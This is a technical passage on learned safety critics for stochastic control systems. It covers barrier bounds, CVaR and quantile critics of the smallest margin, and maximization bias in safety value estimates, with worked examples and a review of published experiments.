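Lower bounds on the failure probability are less common than upper bounds. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* that martingale methods typically bound the safety probability from below but not from above. Some methods that bound it from above require a bounded function, which excludes polynomials on an unbounded state space. Their paper removes that requirement, though a critic trained on a margin between −L and G already meets it because the critic is bounded.

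*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) states the more usual form of the barrier bound. If a function h never exceeds B, and its expected next value is at least αh, then the system fails within T steps with probability at most 1 − α^T h/B. With h at 90 per cent of B and α = 0.99, the bound is 67 per cent at 100 steps and 96 per cent at 300. It never exceeds 100 per cent, so it looks more useful than the critic's bound over long horizons.

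But a discounted critic need not satisfy the condition on h, so its equation doesn't guarantee that it is a barrier function. A reactor at margin 10 that is certain to land on the limit at the next step has the value 10(1 − γ), which is 0.1 at γ = 0.99, and its next value is zero. The barrier condition doesn't allow a positive value to be followed by one that is certain to be zero or less. Without a discount, V(s) ≤ E[V(s′)] in every state, so the condition holds with α = 1 and both routes give 1 − V/G.

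That undiscounted bound can still be far too high. In a 2023 paper, Cosner and colleagues simulated a planar system that must stay inside a square, and they described their bound as "quite conservative" compared with the failure rate in 500 runs. Jang and colleagues criticize martingale bounds in general as conservative. They also describe reachability values and barrier scores as surrogates that do not inherently correspond to the safety probability.

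The bound is loose partly because it uses so little information. The 2024 paper shows that more information can tighten it, replacing Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which also uses the variance of each step and the largest possible drop below the expected value. Suppose the exact undiscounted value is 9 out of 10 and the horizon is 100 steps. If the value has a standard deviation of at most 0.2 at each step and never lands more than 1 below its expectation, Freedman's inequality bounds the failure probability by 0.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent from 1 − V/G.

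The improvement depends on danger building up gradually. Suppose the value is usually steady, but at each step a pump can trip with probability 0.001 and drop the value from 10 to −4. The largest drop is then about 14, and Freedman's inequality gives a bound of 43 per cent, which is worse than the simple bound. Safety critics often face sudden events like this, such as a slip or a gust, and a smooth training record may contain few examples of them.

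Some of the looseness comes from choosing the wrong function. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) examines functions that are at least 1 in every failure state, never negative, and never rise on average within the safe set. It proves that such a function can certify a given lower bound on the safety probability if and only if the bound is true. Any true bound can be certified because the failure probability is itself such a function and gives the exact answer. The undiscounted 1 − V/G also qualifies, but it is larger than the failure probability whenever the margin varies for reasons unconnected with failure. The martingale method can therefore be exact, and the looseness here comes from using the signed margin.

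### Which reading implies which

Wachi and colleagues call constraint X a conservative approximation of constraint Y if every policy that satisfies X also satisfies Y. They assume that costs lie between 0 and 1, and note that the lack of negative costs is important for their theory. A good run can't offset a bad one with such costs, but it can with signed margins, which is why a positive expected margin implies so little.

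The table below assumes exact values, a fixed policy and a margin between −L and G. The worst-case model allows every disturbance that can occur. For the critic, M is the smallest margin over an endless run, except where the table gives a horizon T.

| If this is true | Is E[M] positive? | Is the safety probability at least 1 − δ? | Is the worst-case margin positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin is positive | Yes | Yes, for every δ | Yes |
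| Safety probability is 1 | Yes | Yes, for every δ | Not always: the model may allow disturbances of probability zero |
| Safety probability is at least 1 − δ, with δ above zero | Not always: a rare failure may be very deep | Yes | Not always |
| E[M] is positive | Yes | Guaranteed if E[M] ≥ (1 − δ)G | Not always |
| Discounted critic V is positive | Not always: the recovering reactor is a counterexample | Guaranteed up to step T if V ≥ (1 − δγ^T)G | Not always |
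| Discounted critic V is negative | No | No, if δ is below \|V\|/L | No |

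## Critics for bad outcomes: tail averages and quantiles of the smallest margin

When a critic averages over all runs, good runs can offset bad ones. A critic that describes only the lower end of the distribution of M can avoid much of this offsetting. The two usual measures are a quantile and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which control engineers borrowed from finance.

### Two measures of the lower tail

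The α-quantile of M is the lowest number y for which M ≤ y has probability at least α. CVaR at level α is the average of M over its worst fraction α of outcomes. For example, the reactor's plan B ends at −20 with probability 0.01 and at +1 otherwise. Its worst tenth consists of the failures, which make up 1 per cent of runs, and another 9 per cent that end at +1. Its CVaR at 10 per cent is therefore

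(0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = −1.1.

At α = 1, CVaR equals the expected smallest margin E[M]. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome. The designer can therefore lower α to move gradually from the average reading of "safe" to nearly the worst-case reading.

A positive CVaR at level α implies that the failure probability is below α. If a fraction α or more of the runs failed, the worst fraction α would all be failures, with margins of zero or less, so their average could not be positive. The converse is false. Plan B fails in only 1 per cent of runs, yet its CVaR is negative at α = 10 per cent and becomes positive only when α exceeds 21 per cent.

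The size of a positive CVaR gives a tighter bound. Let G be an upper limit on the margin, and let p be the failure probability. Within the worst fraction α, failures contribute at most zero to the average and the other runs at most G, so CVaR can't exceed (1 − p/α)G. Hence

P(failure) ≤ α (1 − CVaR_α(M)/G).

With α = 1, this is the earlier bound 1 − E[M]/G.

The α-quantile of the smallest margin is positive if and only if the failure probability is below α. The quantile test is therefore the chance constraint in another form, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the margin. The following figures are for the three cooling plans.

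| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 20% | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| CVaR at 10% | −10 | −1.1 | −1 |
| 5% quantile | −10 | +1 | −1 |

Plan B is the only plan with a positive 5 per cent quantile and the only one that fails in fewer than one run in twenty. But the quantile would still be +1 if plan B's failures ended at −200 instead of −20. CVaR reflects how deep the failures go, but it is sensitive to α. Its ranking of the three plans reverses completely when α changes from 20 to 10 per cent.

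CVaR also depends on the scale of the margin. If the engineer clips every failure at −1, plan B's CVaR at 10 per cent rises from −1.1 to +0.8. The positive value correctly implies that plan B fails in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, because the proof above holds for any scale. A negative CVaR, however, may only mean that the scale gives deep failures a lot of weight.

### Safe sets with a tolerance

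*A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) defines safety using CVaR. In terms of margins, a state belongs to the paper's "risk-sensitive safe set" if some policy achieves CVaR_α(M) ≥ −r over a fixed horizon. A positive tolerance r permits shallow violations, which is useful when some violation is unavoidable. Lowering α or r can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

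For r = 0, they state that some policy keeps the failure probability at or below α. This holds when CVaR is strictly positive, but may not hold when CVaR is zero. For example, a system that always ends exactly on its limit has a CVaR of zero, but it always fails under their definition.

Their example is a stormwater pond that overflows at a depth of five feet. Runoff takes one of ten random values every five minutes for four hours, and a valve can be open or shut. Keeping the valve open is always best, so they could estimate the true CVaR by simulating 100,000 storms from each starting level. They concluded that the pond was probably too small because, even when it started empty, the average peak depth in the worst fraction α of storms was at least a quarter of a foot above the limit for most values of α they tried.

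The water level in this model never falls during a storm, so the smallest margin is always the last one. The example therefore doesn't test how the method handles a margin that dips and recovers.

### Why the same α cannot apply at every step

Replacing the average in the safety recursion with an average over the worst fraction α of next states does not give the CVaR of the smallest margin.

Suppose a reactor at margin 10 fails only if its pump trips on the first step and its backup pump trips on the second, each with probability 0.1. The margin drops to −10 if the reactor fails and otherwise stays at 10. Since 1 per cent of runs fail, CVaR at 10 per cent is (−0.1 + 0.9)/0.1 = 8. The stepwise recursion gives −10. Once the first pump has tripped, the worst tenth of next outcomes are all failures, so the recursion gives that state the value −10. The first pump trips with probability 0.1, so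 that state makes up the whole worst tenth at the start, and the starting value is also −10.

The runs in which the first pump trips already make up a tenth of all runs, so from that point on the calculation should average over all of them instead of selecting the worst tenth again. In general, the fraction α has to be divided unequally among the next states, with shares that average to α but can individually be anything from 0 to 1.

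The stepwise value can also be too high. Suppose the reactor is equally likely to move to a steady state with margin 1 or a risky state with margin 10. From the risky state, it falls to −10 with probability 0.02 and otherwise stays at 10. Over whole runs, CVaR at 10 per cent is (0.01 × (−10) + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = −0.1. The stepwise recursion gives the risky state a value of (0.02 × (−10) + 0.08 × 10)/0.1 = 6, so at the start the worst tenth consists of steady runs and the value is +1. The recursion averages over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes from the risky state, where good outcomes offset the failures, instead of the correct 2 per cent, which contains only failures.

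If a state's stepwise value is positive, the probability that the next state's value is zero or less is below α. The probability of failing within T steps is therefore below 1 − (1 − α)^T. With α = 0.1 and ten steps, that bound is 65 per cent. To guarantee a risk of one in a thousand over a 600-step flight, α must be about 1.7 in a million, the same as the fraction of gusts that the truncated worst-case calculation could leave out.

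A third possibility is to require a positive CVaR of the margin at each time separately. Chapman and colleagues contrast their whole-trajectory requirement with earlier work that did this. Suppose that at each of ten times, a different 1 per cent of runs has a margin of −1 and the rest have a margin of +1. The CVaR at 10 per cent is then +0.8 at every time. But a tenth of all runs fail at some point, so the CVaR of M at the same level is −1.

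The changing shares also affect decisions. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a policy that is optimal at the start may not be optimal when reassessed later. In an example, a pump trips with probability 0.1, and the operator must then choose plan A or plan B. If the pump doesn't trip, the margin stays at 10. Viewed from the start, the runs with a trip are the worst tenth, so CVaR at 10 per cent is 8 with plan A and 0.79 with plan B, which favours A. An operator who recalculates CVaR at 10 per cent after the trip gets −10 for A and −1.1 for B, and so switches to B.

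### Computing the tail average of a minimum

Both of the 2019 papers first replace the minimum by a sum of exponentials, which turns the problem into one about total cost. For any sharpness κ > 0,

M ≥ −(1/κ) log( sum over t of exp(−κ g(s_t)) ),

and the two sides differ by at most log(T + 1)/κ over T steps. The papers then add the current share of α to the state, so that a recursion can update it as the run unfolds.

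In their work on the pond, Chapman and colleagues conjectured that this recursion gives the right answer and supported the conjecture with simulations. The recursion's estimate of the exponential cost exceeded the simulated one by up to nearly 19 times its size, with the larger differences at small values of α. With κ = 10 per foot, as they used, the largest excess amounts to about 0.3 feet of water, on the cautious side. The second 2019 paper announced a proof for a class of linear systems. But *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) still described the derivation of the underlying algorithm as an open research question.

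The 2021 paper avoids the difficulty by proving a bound that needs no addition to the state:

CVaR_α(M) ≥ −(1/κ) log( (1/α) E[ sum over t of exp(−κ g(s_t)) ] ).

The proof replaces the minimum with the sum of exponentials, moves the logarithm outside the tail average by Jensen's inequality, and then uses the fact that a non-negative cost averages at most 1/α times its overall mean in the worst fraction α of runs. This leaves an ordinary expected total cost, which standard dynamic programming can minimize. The same solution works for every α, because α only divides this cost.

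The same expected sum is also an upper bound on the probability of failure. In every failed run, at least one margin is zero or less, so at least one exponential is 1 or more, and so is the sum.

The bound can be very loose. For plan B at α = 10 per cent, with the sum taken over the start and the next step, the true CVaR is −1.1, but κ = 1 gives −17.7 and even the best κ gives only about −12.6. If κ is small, the sum of exponentials approximates the minimum poorly. If κ is large, the rare deep failure dominates the expectation. Chapman and colleagues note that the last step of the proof works poorly as α approaches zero, but better when a few runs account for most of the total cost. In their examples, which include a heating or cooling system that must stay between 20 and 21 °C, they raised κ until the estimated safe sets stopped visibly improving.

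Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, give an exact method. It uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(M) = max over c of { c − (1/α) E[ max(c − M, 0) ] }.

For a fixed reference level c, the expectation is the average shortfall of M below c. A program can minimize it by dynamic programming if the state includes the running minimum, which is also needed to make the recursion for E[M] correct. The program then repeats the calculation for other values of c and keeps the best result. For plan B at 10 per cent, the best c is 1, which gives 1 − 10 × 0.01 × 21 = −1.1.

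Throughout the run, the controller keeps the level c chosen at the start. In the pump trip example, c = 10. After the trip, the average shortfall below c is 2 under plan A and 9.21 under plan B, so the controller stays with plan A, as intended.

The method requires an extra state variable and a separate calculation for every c, though the results serve all values of α and r. Chapman and colleagues demonstrate it on a system of two stormwater tanks, aiming to compare designs by how severely they overflow into the sewers. They acknowledge that the method does not scale well and regard it mainly as a tool for the design stage, when long computations are acceptable.

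### Learning the whole distribution

For a fixed policy, a critic can learn the entire distribution of M without adding the running minimum to the state. Let X(s) stand for the random smallest margin from state s onwards. Then

X(s) has the same distribution as min{ g(s), X(s′) },

where both the next state s′ and the outcome from there are random. To form a training target, a program observes s′, draws an outcome x from the critic's current distribution at s′, and computes min{g(s), x}. The minimum acts on individual outcomes, and any averaging comes afterwards, so Jensen's inequality never enters.

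For the reactor that recovers, this gives the start state its two correct outcomes, 1 and −4, each with probability 1/2. From these we can compute E[M] = −1.5, the safety probability, and every quantile and CVaR.

In practice, the critic needs a finite description of the distribution. A quantile critic stores N quantile estimates for each state and action, usually at levels 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on. Training raises the estimate for level τ with weight τ when a target lies above it and lowers it with weight 1 − τ when a target lies below it. These updates balance when a fraction τ of the targets lies below the estimate.

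This description can miss rare failures completely. Suppose a reactor at margin 1 fails with probability 0.01 at every step, after which it stays at −20. With N = 25, the lowest quantile is at the 2 per cent level. One step before the end, only 1 per cent of outcomes are failures, so all 25 quantiles are +1. The target for the step before that is built from those 25 values, so it also contains only 1 per cent failures, and its quantiles are all +1 too. Over 100 steps, 63 per cent of runs fail, but a perfectly trained critic still has every quantile at +1. To detect a failure probability of one in a million per step, this kind of critic would need 500,000 quantiles. Targets from complete episodes avoid the repeated loss, because failures over the full 100 steps are common enough to show up in the quantiles.

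### Discounts and the choice of actions

Without a discount, the distributional recursion can have many solutions, just like the ordinary one. Adding a step counter or a discount solves this, but the form of the discount matters.

The usual form replaces each sampled outcome x with (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), x}. The critic then learns the distribution of discounted path values instead of the distribution of smallest margins. For the reactor that recovers, the two outcomes at γ = 0.99 are 1 and −3.81, which average −1.41. As γ approaches 1, the average approaches the correct −1.5, while the ordinary critic's value stays at 1. But at γ = 0.5 both outcomes are 1, so even the lowest quantile is 1, although half of the runs fail.

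The alternative is to sample the coin toss instead of averaging over it, so that the target is g(s) with probability 1 − γ and min{g(s), x} otherwise. The critic then learns the exact distribution of the smallest margin up to a random stop, and the probability that this margin is at or below zero is the discounted failure probability. This update is also a contraction, because the targets computed from any two estimates share the g(s) part, which has weight 1 − γ.

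So far the policy has been fixed. If the controller uses the critic to pick actions, the distribution is still correct for the resulting policy, but that policy may not be the best one. In the pump trip example, a controller that picks the action with the highest CVaR at 10 per cent in each state will choose plan B after the trip. The critic then correctly gives the start a CVaR of 0.79, although plan A would have given 8. Finding the better policy requires the running minimum and the reference level c as extra inputs. This problem doesn't arise for a monitor that only evaluates a fixed fallback controller.

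### A quantile critic for safe exploration

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, used a quantile critic of this kind to monitor a robot that was learning a new task. They first trained a safety policy in simulation and froze it and its critics. A second policy then learned to reach arbitrary goal positions, and the program handed control to the safety policy whenever the critics indicated too much risk.

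Two groups of critics informed the switch. The reachability critics applied the usual discounted safety update, with γ = 0.99, to each of 25 quantiles. They therefore learned the distribution of discounted path values under the safety policy. The other group learned the distribution of an ordinary discounted sum of rewards, which the program converted into the number of steps the safety policy would need to reach a set of stable states. Both groups had five networks. (The method also discards the highest quantiles to reduce optimism, but only in the reward critics and only on one of the two test systems.)

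To assess an action, the program averaged the worst tenth of the quantiles, which estimates CVaR at 10 per cent. For the reachability critics, this meant averaging two or three quantiles per network. The margin was scaled to be 1 at the centre of the allowed range and 0 at its edge, and the program treated an average below 0.1 as maximal risk. Otherwise it used the number of steps. For a cart balancing a pole, the safety policy took over when the worst-tenth average exceeded 70 steps and gave control back once it fell to 30.

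Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues set these thresholds by hand rather than deriving them from a permitted failure probability. Even an exact, undiscounted 10 per cent CVaR above zero would only show that the safety policy fails less than one time in ten from that state and action. Avoiding mistakes over a million steps requires a far stronger guarantee.

Mistakes were still rare. With the variant chosen for each system, the worst of 12 runs on the cart had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and the worst of nine runs on a simulated drone had seven in a million steps. Some runs had none. On the cart, the goal-seeking policy reached about 70 per cent of its goals, compared with 98 per cent for a standard method that ignored safety. With both thresholds at 30 steps, no run on the cart had a mistake, but the policy reached few of its goals.

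It is hard to say how much the quantiles of the margin contributed. When the reachability critics alone controlled the switch, safety on the cart was "catastrophic". Adding them to the step-count critics helped on both systems, but the experiments did not compare them with a reachability critic that learns only an average, and kept the level at 10 per cent throughout. The set-ups as described include random actions and noisy starting states but no gusts or other random disturbances, so they hardly test the case in which the two kinds of critic differ most.

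All the mistakes on the cart at the 70/30 setting happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the program had switched too late. In a typical case, the step-count networks' predictions differed widely beforehand, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suspect that the safety policy had had little training in those states. One of the four safety policies led to no mistakes in its three runs, while another led to more than 25.

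### Quantiles of a sum

Most quantile critics in safe reinforcement learning estimate quantiles of a different quantity, the discounted sum of costs over an episode. For example, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) limits the CVaR of the summed cost to 25, with α = 50 per cent, on a standard set of simulated robots. A policy can satisfy this limit even if every run includes some violations, so the constraint does not by itself limit the probability of failure.

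Adding a cost to a future sum is a linear operation, so a critic that learns only averages already gets the right expected total. Learning quantiles of that sum just adds information about its spread. For a smallest margin, learning quantiles also corrects the average.

### Errors in the tail

Keswani and colleagues prove a bound on tail errors that applies to margins as well, because it uses nothing about sums. Let δ be the root-mean-square error of the critic's quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. The error in CVaR at level α is then at most

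δ/√α.

CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the worst fraction α, so its error is at most the root-mean-square error within that fraction. If all of the critic's error lies there, which is the worst case, the mean square error within the fraction is δ²/α. The error in CVaR is therefore at most δ/√α.

With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, CVaR can be wrong by as much as 1. A critic has this error if its quantiles are too high by 1 throughout the lowest hundredth and exact everywhere else. It would still score well on ordinary measures of accuracy, because they give the worst hundredth of outcomes only a hundredth of the weight. With the same δ and α = 0.001, the limit on the CVaR error rises to about 3.2.

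To compensate, an engineer can require the learned CVaR to exceed zero by at least δ/√α. Keswani and colleagues describe the corresponding correction for their cost limit but don't apply it. They argue that δ is unknown, because it depends on the true distribution, and that the training loss quickly became small. But the training loss compares the critic with its own targets, which may share its errors. For example, the critic with 25 quantiles that missed a 63 per cent failure rate had the lowest loss possible for its targets.

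The correction also limits how small a risk the critic can certify. The learned CVaR can't exceed the cap G on the margin, so the test can succeed only if δ/√α is less than G, or equivalently if α is larger than (δ/G)². For the drone, with a cap of five metres and a δ of ten centimetres, this lower limit on α is 0.0004. A critic with every quantile at five metres would have a δ of exactly ten centimetres if one flight in 2,500 ended with a margin of zero and all the others stayed at the cap.

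## Why choosing the best-looking action makes a critic optimistic

A learned critic always has some error, and a controller that takes the action with the highest score tends to take one whose error is positive. The chosen action's score is therefore too high on average, even if the error for each action averages zero. The same thing happens in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. In reinforcement learning, this effect is called maximization bias.

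### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose the critic's estimate for an action a is Q̂(a) = Q(a) + e(a), where Q(a) is the correct value and the error e(a) averages zero over repeated training runs. For any fixed action b, the largest estimate is at least Q̂(b), so its average is at least Q(b). This holds for every b, including the best action, and therefore

E[ max over a of Q̂(a) ] ≥ max over a of Q(a).

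The inequality is strict whenever the errors sometimes make another action score higher than the best one. If ten actions are equally good and their errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, the maximum is about 0.31 too high on average. An unsafe state with a true value of −0.1 then appears to be worth about +0.21 on average.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced failures of Q-learning to this effect. For n equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, they calculated an average overestimate of ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), before discounting. The bias is largest when all actions are equally good, and it vanishes when the error ranges of the best and second-best actions don't overlap. This is unfortunate for a safety critic. If the drone will hit the wall whatever it does, and every crash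 counts as −1, all its actions are equally good, so the bias is largest when a crash is unavoidable.

The error can be large even when a program stores its estimates in an exact table. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) had a program learn the values of 170 one-dollar roulette bets and of walking away, which pays nothing. Nearly all the bets lose about five cents on average. After 100,000 updates of every action, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22, or more than $9 when the step sizes shrank more slowly. The estimates eventually converge to the correct values, but only after far more updates.

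When actions are continuous, a policy network trained to choose actions the critic scores highly usually replaces the maximum. The bias remains because the policy exploits regions where the critic's predictions are too high, as *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) explains.

### What the safety target does with the error

For a critic that scores actions, the safety target is

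(1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) }.

The minimum caps the estimate for s′ at the present margin, g(s). An overestimate therefore has no effect if the correct value at s′ is well above g(s). If the correct value is well below g(s), because the danger lies ahead, almost all of the overestimate passes into the target. For a drone with a present margin of 3 and a next state with a correct value of −0.1, the correct target at γ = 0.99 is −0.07. With the ten noisy actions above, the target averages +0.24.

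Most states on the boundary of the safe set, where a safety filter has to decide whether to act, are of this kind. A drone that can only just stop before the wall has a value near zero, but its current margin may still be several metres, so the cap is too high to prevent an overestimate.

The error can also build up from step to step. The drone with the dying battery hovers at margin 3 and then drops to −1. If it has ten equivalent actions and the network makes fresh errors of the same size at every step, the average estimate is −0.66 one second before the fall, −0.31 two seconds before and +0.02 three seconds before. A monitor that uses the sign of this average therefore gives two seconds' warning, whereas the exact discounted value gives 28. Ten seconds before the fall, the estimate is +2.3 and the exact value is −0.6. Further back from the fall, the estimates level off near the present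 margin of 3 and contain almost no information about the future.

This calculation assumes that the errors never shrink, which is plausible for a network of limited size but not for a table with suitable step sizes. Ordinary critics, which add up rewards, don't have the cap. Thrun and Schwartz often saw one of their networks overshoot its targets by 10 or more in a task where the largest reward was 1. With their best method, a simulated robot with five actions failed to learn at all when γ was 0.98 or higher. Safety critics commonly use 0.99. Thrun and Schwartz suggested including more observed steps in each target, so that it depends less on estimates. Chen and colleagues' λ-Reachability method does this for margins.

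### Choosing an action after the noise is known

The same inequality produces another error when the average is over gusts of wind instead of errors in training. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next gust blows left or right. The drone's margin will be 1 if it leans against the gust and −2 if it leans the other way. Whichever direction it chooses, its expected margin is −0.5 and it fails half the time. A program that picks the action after the gust is known gets a margin of 1 every time, but the real drone has to lean before the gust arrives.

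Standard Q-learning correctly averages over the gusts that may follow each action before taking the maximum over actions. The safety equation of Rao and colleagues also averages over next states first, so the action is chosen before the noise is known. The maximum over a′ in the target is taken after s′ is known, which is legitimate because the controller will also know s′ when it picks a′.

Other training set-ups get the order wrong:

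- A program draws one gust in a simulator, tries every action against it and keeps the best result as the target. In a deterministic simulator this is a correct way to compute the maximum, so an engineer who adds noise to existing code can introduce the error without noticing.
- A planner draws a whole sequence of gusts, finds the best plan for that sequence, and averages the results over many sequences.
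- The simulated state contains information about the coming gust that the real sensors won't have.
- A program learns from recorded trips by giving extra weight to the best outcomes from each state, and so credits the action with what was really a lucky gust.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) shows how to avoid the mistake with recorded data. Its method first fits the value of each state and action to driving records by least squares, which averages over random outcomes. It then fits a second function towards the best of these values among the actions in the data. Restricting the choice to recorded actions also helps because a network may badly overestimate the value of actions missing from the data.

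The error from choosing too late remains no matter how accurate the estimates are, unlike maximization bias. The same is true of the upward Jensen gap between the critic's value and the expected smallest margin. Neither can be corrected by a better network, a larger data set, or the remedies for maximization bias.

### Double estimators and pessimistic critics

Van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, trained on separate data. The method chooses the action with the highest estimate in A and uses B's estimate of that action's value. Because B's errors are independent of the choice, B's estimate for the chosen action is correct on average, and the true value of that action can't exceed the true maximum. The double estimate is therefore never too high on average. It is right on average when all actions are equally good, and too low when the method sometimes chooses a worse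 one. For two actions worth 0.1 and −0.1, with the same errors as before, the ordinary maximum averages 0.14 and the double estimate averages 0.05.

Methods that use deep networks usually only partly separate the choice of an action from its evaluation. Hsu and colleagues write the safety update with a double estimator, in which the current network picks the action and a target network evaluates it. The target network is usually an older copy of the current one, so the two share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) instead trained two value functions on each other's estimates and reduced overestimation further across 57 Atari games.

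Another remedy is to train several critics and use the lowest estimate for each action. The table gives the average error of the maximum over ten equally good actions, assuming all errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Number of critics | Using the average of the critics | Using the lowest critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| 2 | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| 4 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
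| 10 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) states more generally that averaging a finite number of critics never removes the overestimate completely, and that taking the lowest can move the bias from positive to negative. Four is the right number of critics in this example, but the right number depends on how many actions are nearly tied and how large the errors are, which an engineer seldom knows. Critics trained on the same data also share errors. If the records contain no failure from a certain state, all the critics may overrate it, and the lowest estimate is then little better than any other.

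Too much pessimism causes problems of its own, because the minimum with g(s) limits upward errors but not downward ones. Suppose a drone can hover for ever at margin 3, and its critic takes the lowest of ten estimates, with the error of −0.14 from the table at every step. At γ = 0.99 these errors add up to about −14, which puts the learned value near −11. The filter would then intervene in a state that is perfectly safe. (Clipping the critic at the lowest possible margin limits the size of this error but leaves the value negative.)

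Code borrowed from reward-based methods can also have the wrong sign. When a critic predicts cost instead of margin, the cautious choice is the highest estimate, as a footnote in *IL-SOAR* (2025) points out for its own cost critics. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this rule. It trains four cost critics and uses the higher estimate from two randomly drawn critics in each target. In the deployed filter, it uses the highest estimate from all four, which it calls a heuristic. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses the lower estimate from two cost critics "to prevent overestimation", but this makes the agent look safer than it is.

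Truncated quantile critics offer finer control by pooling the quantiles of several critics, sorting them and discarding the highest few, or the lowest few if they are costs. Overestimates tend to collect at the top of the pool, so truncation lowers the value most where the critics disagree, but it also lowers the value where outcomes really do vary. For example, the reactor's plan A ends at +10 with probability 0.9 and at −10 otherwise, an average of 8. If a critic represents this exactly with 20 quantiles, discarding the top two lowers the average to 7.8. But if a failure is so rare that every quantile is +1, discarding some of them does not change the average.

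### An adversary's minimum pushes the other way

A worst-case critic takes a maximum over actions and a minimum over disturbances. The minimum of noisy estimates is too low for the same reason that the maximum is too high. If the gusts are equally harmful and the errors are independent for each pair of action and gust, the last column of the table also applies here, with the number of gusts replacing the number of critics. With ten actions, the error is +0.13 for two gusts and −0.14 for ten.

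A weak adversary still makes the score too high, so the net error can be positive or negative. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes how taking the lower of two critics' estimates can add further pessimism. Adversarial disturbances make the paired critics disagree more, so using the lower estimate leads to persistent underestimation. The paper penalizes excessive disagreement during training, which reduced the disagreement and gave consistently higher robustness scores than an earlier method.

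### What experiments have measured

Experiments on these remedies mostly use critics that add up costs. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals among ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. It compared four variants, all of which learned 32 quantiles of the summed task cost. One had no safety penalty, one penalized the average cost of violations, and two penalized the CVaR of that cost at different levels. Over 100 test episodes, 20 for each of five random seeds, they reached 239, 329, 448 and 448 goals respectively. The CVaR penalty helped the robot reach more goals but didn't make it safer as measured by average violation cost, which was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all four variants.

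Enwerem and colleagues give overestimation as their motivation but didn't measure it. Every variant they compared used quantiles, so the comparison can't show whether quantiles reduce the bias. Quantiles alone may not reduce it, because the algorithm still averages the quantiles for each action and then picks the action with the best average, which is the step that causes the bias.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) measured the bias of their cost critics in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. Their method, COX-Q, combines pooled quantile critics with a rule that limits the expected cost of exploration. They compared the predicted cost with the cost recorded in evaluation runs on five simulated navigation tasks, with ten training runs each. Early in training, the critics predicted too little cost, and the robots exceeded their cost limit. COX-Q's bias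 then converged to zero, while the other methods were unstable or too cautious.

Truncation can't explain this result, because Li and colleagues had switched it off for these tasks, where discarding too many quantiles can slow learning. They attribute the early underestimates to how rarely costs occur. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) address a related cause in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. As a robot becomes safer, new experience pushes the old failures out of its limited memory, which can make its critic too optimistic. They keep failures in a separate store and include some in every training batch.

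COX-Q did use truncation in a driving simulator, where Li and colleagues trained each method once and tested it in 2,000 episodes. At an intersection without traffic lights, COX-Q had 12 collisions. A method with the same kind of critics but a different exploration rule had 18, and two methods without quantiles had 23 and 33. The difference between 12 and 18 could easily be chance. Even the larger differences are weak evidence about the critics, because each method had only one training run.

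No published experiment appears to have isolated maximization bias in critics trained on smallest margins. The closest evidence comes from Hsu and colleagues, who compared the sign of their learned values with what happened when they ran the learned policy.

| System | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 7.9% | 2.5% |
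| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game between two cars | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The errors lean towards optimism in all four systems, although the critics used a double estimator. The discount can't be the reason, because the exact discounted value errs on the cautious side in this formulation, which also requires reaching a goal. Random dynamics can't be the reason either, since the motion was deterministic. The remaining explanation is learning error, which includes more than maximization bias. In the pursuit game, each car chose among three steering commands. If the errors were independent, selection alone would make the values slightly too low, yet this system had the highest rate of false successes. Hsu and colleagues examined one failure closely and found that the game had reached a rarely visited state where the network was inaccurate, which may be one cause of the false successes.

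Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, raise the same concern about rare situations. They note that a learned safety value can err in either direction, so unusual arrangements of obstacles can cause unsafe states to be marked safe without warning. Their method requires the learned value to satisfy an inequality that keeps it on the cautious side, and searches for counterexamples during training.

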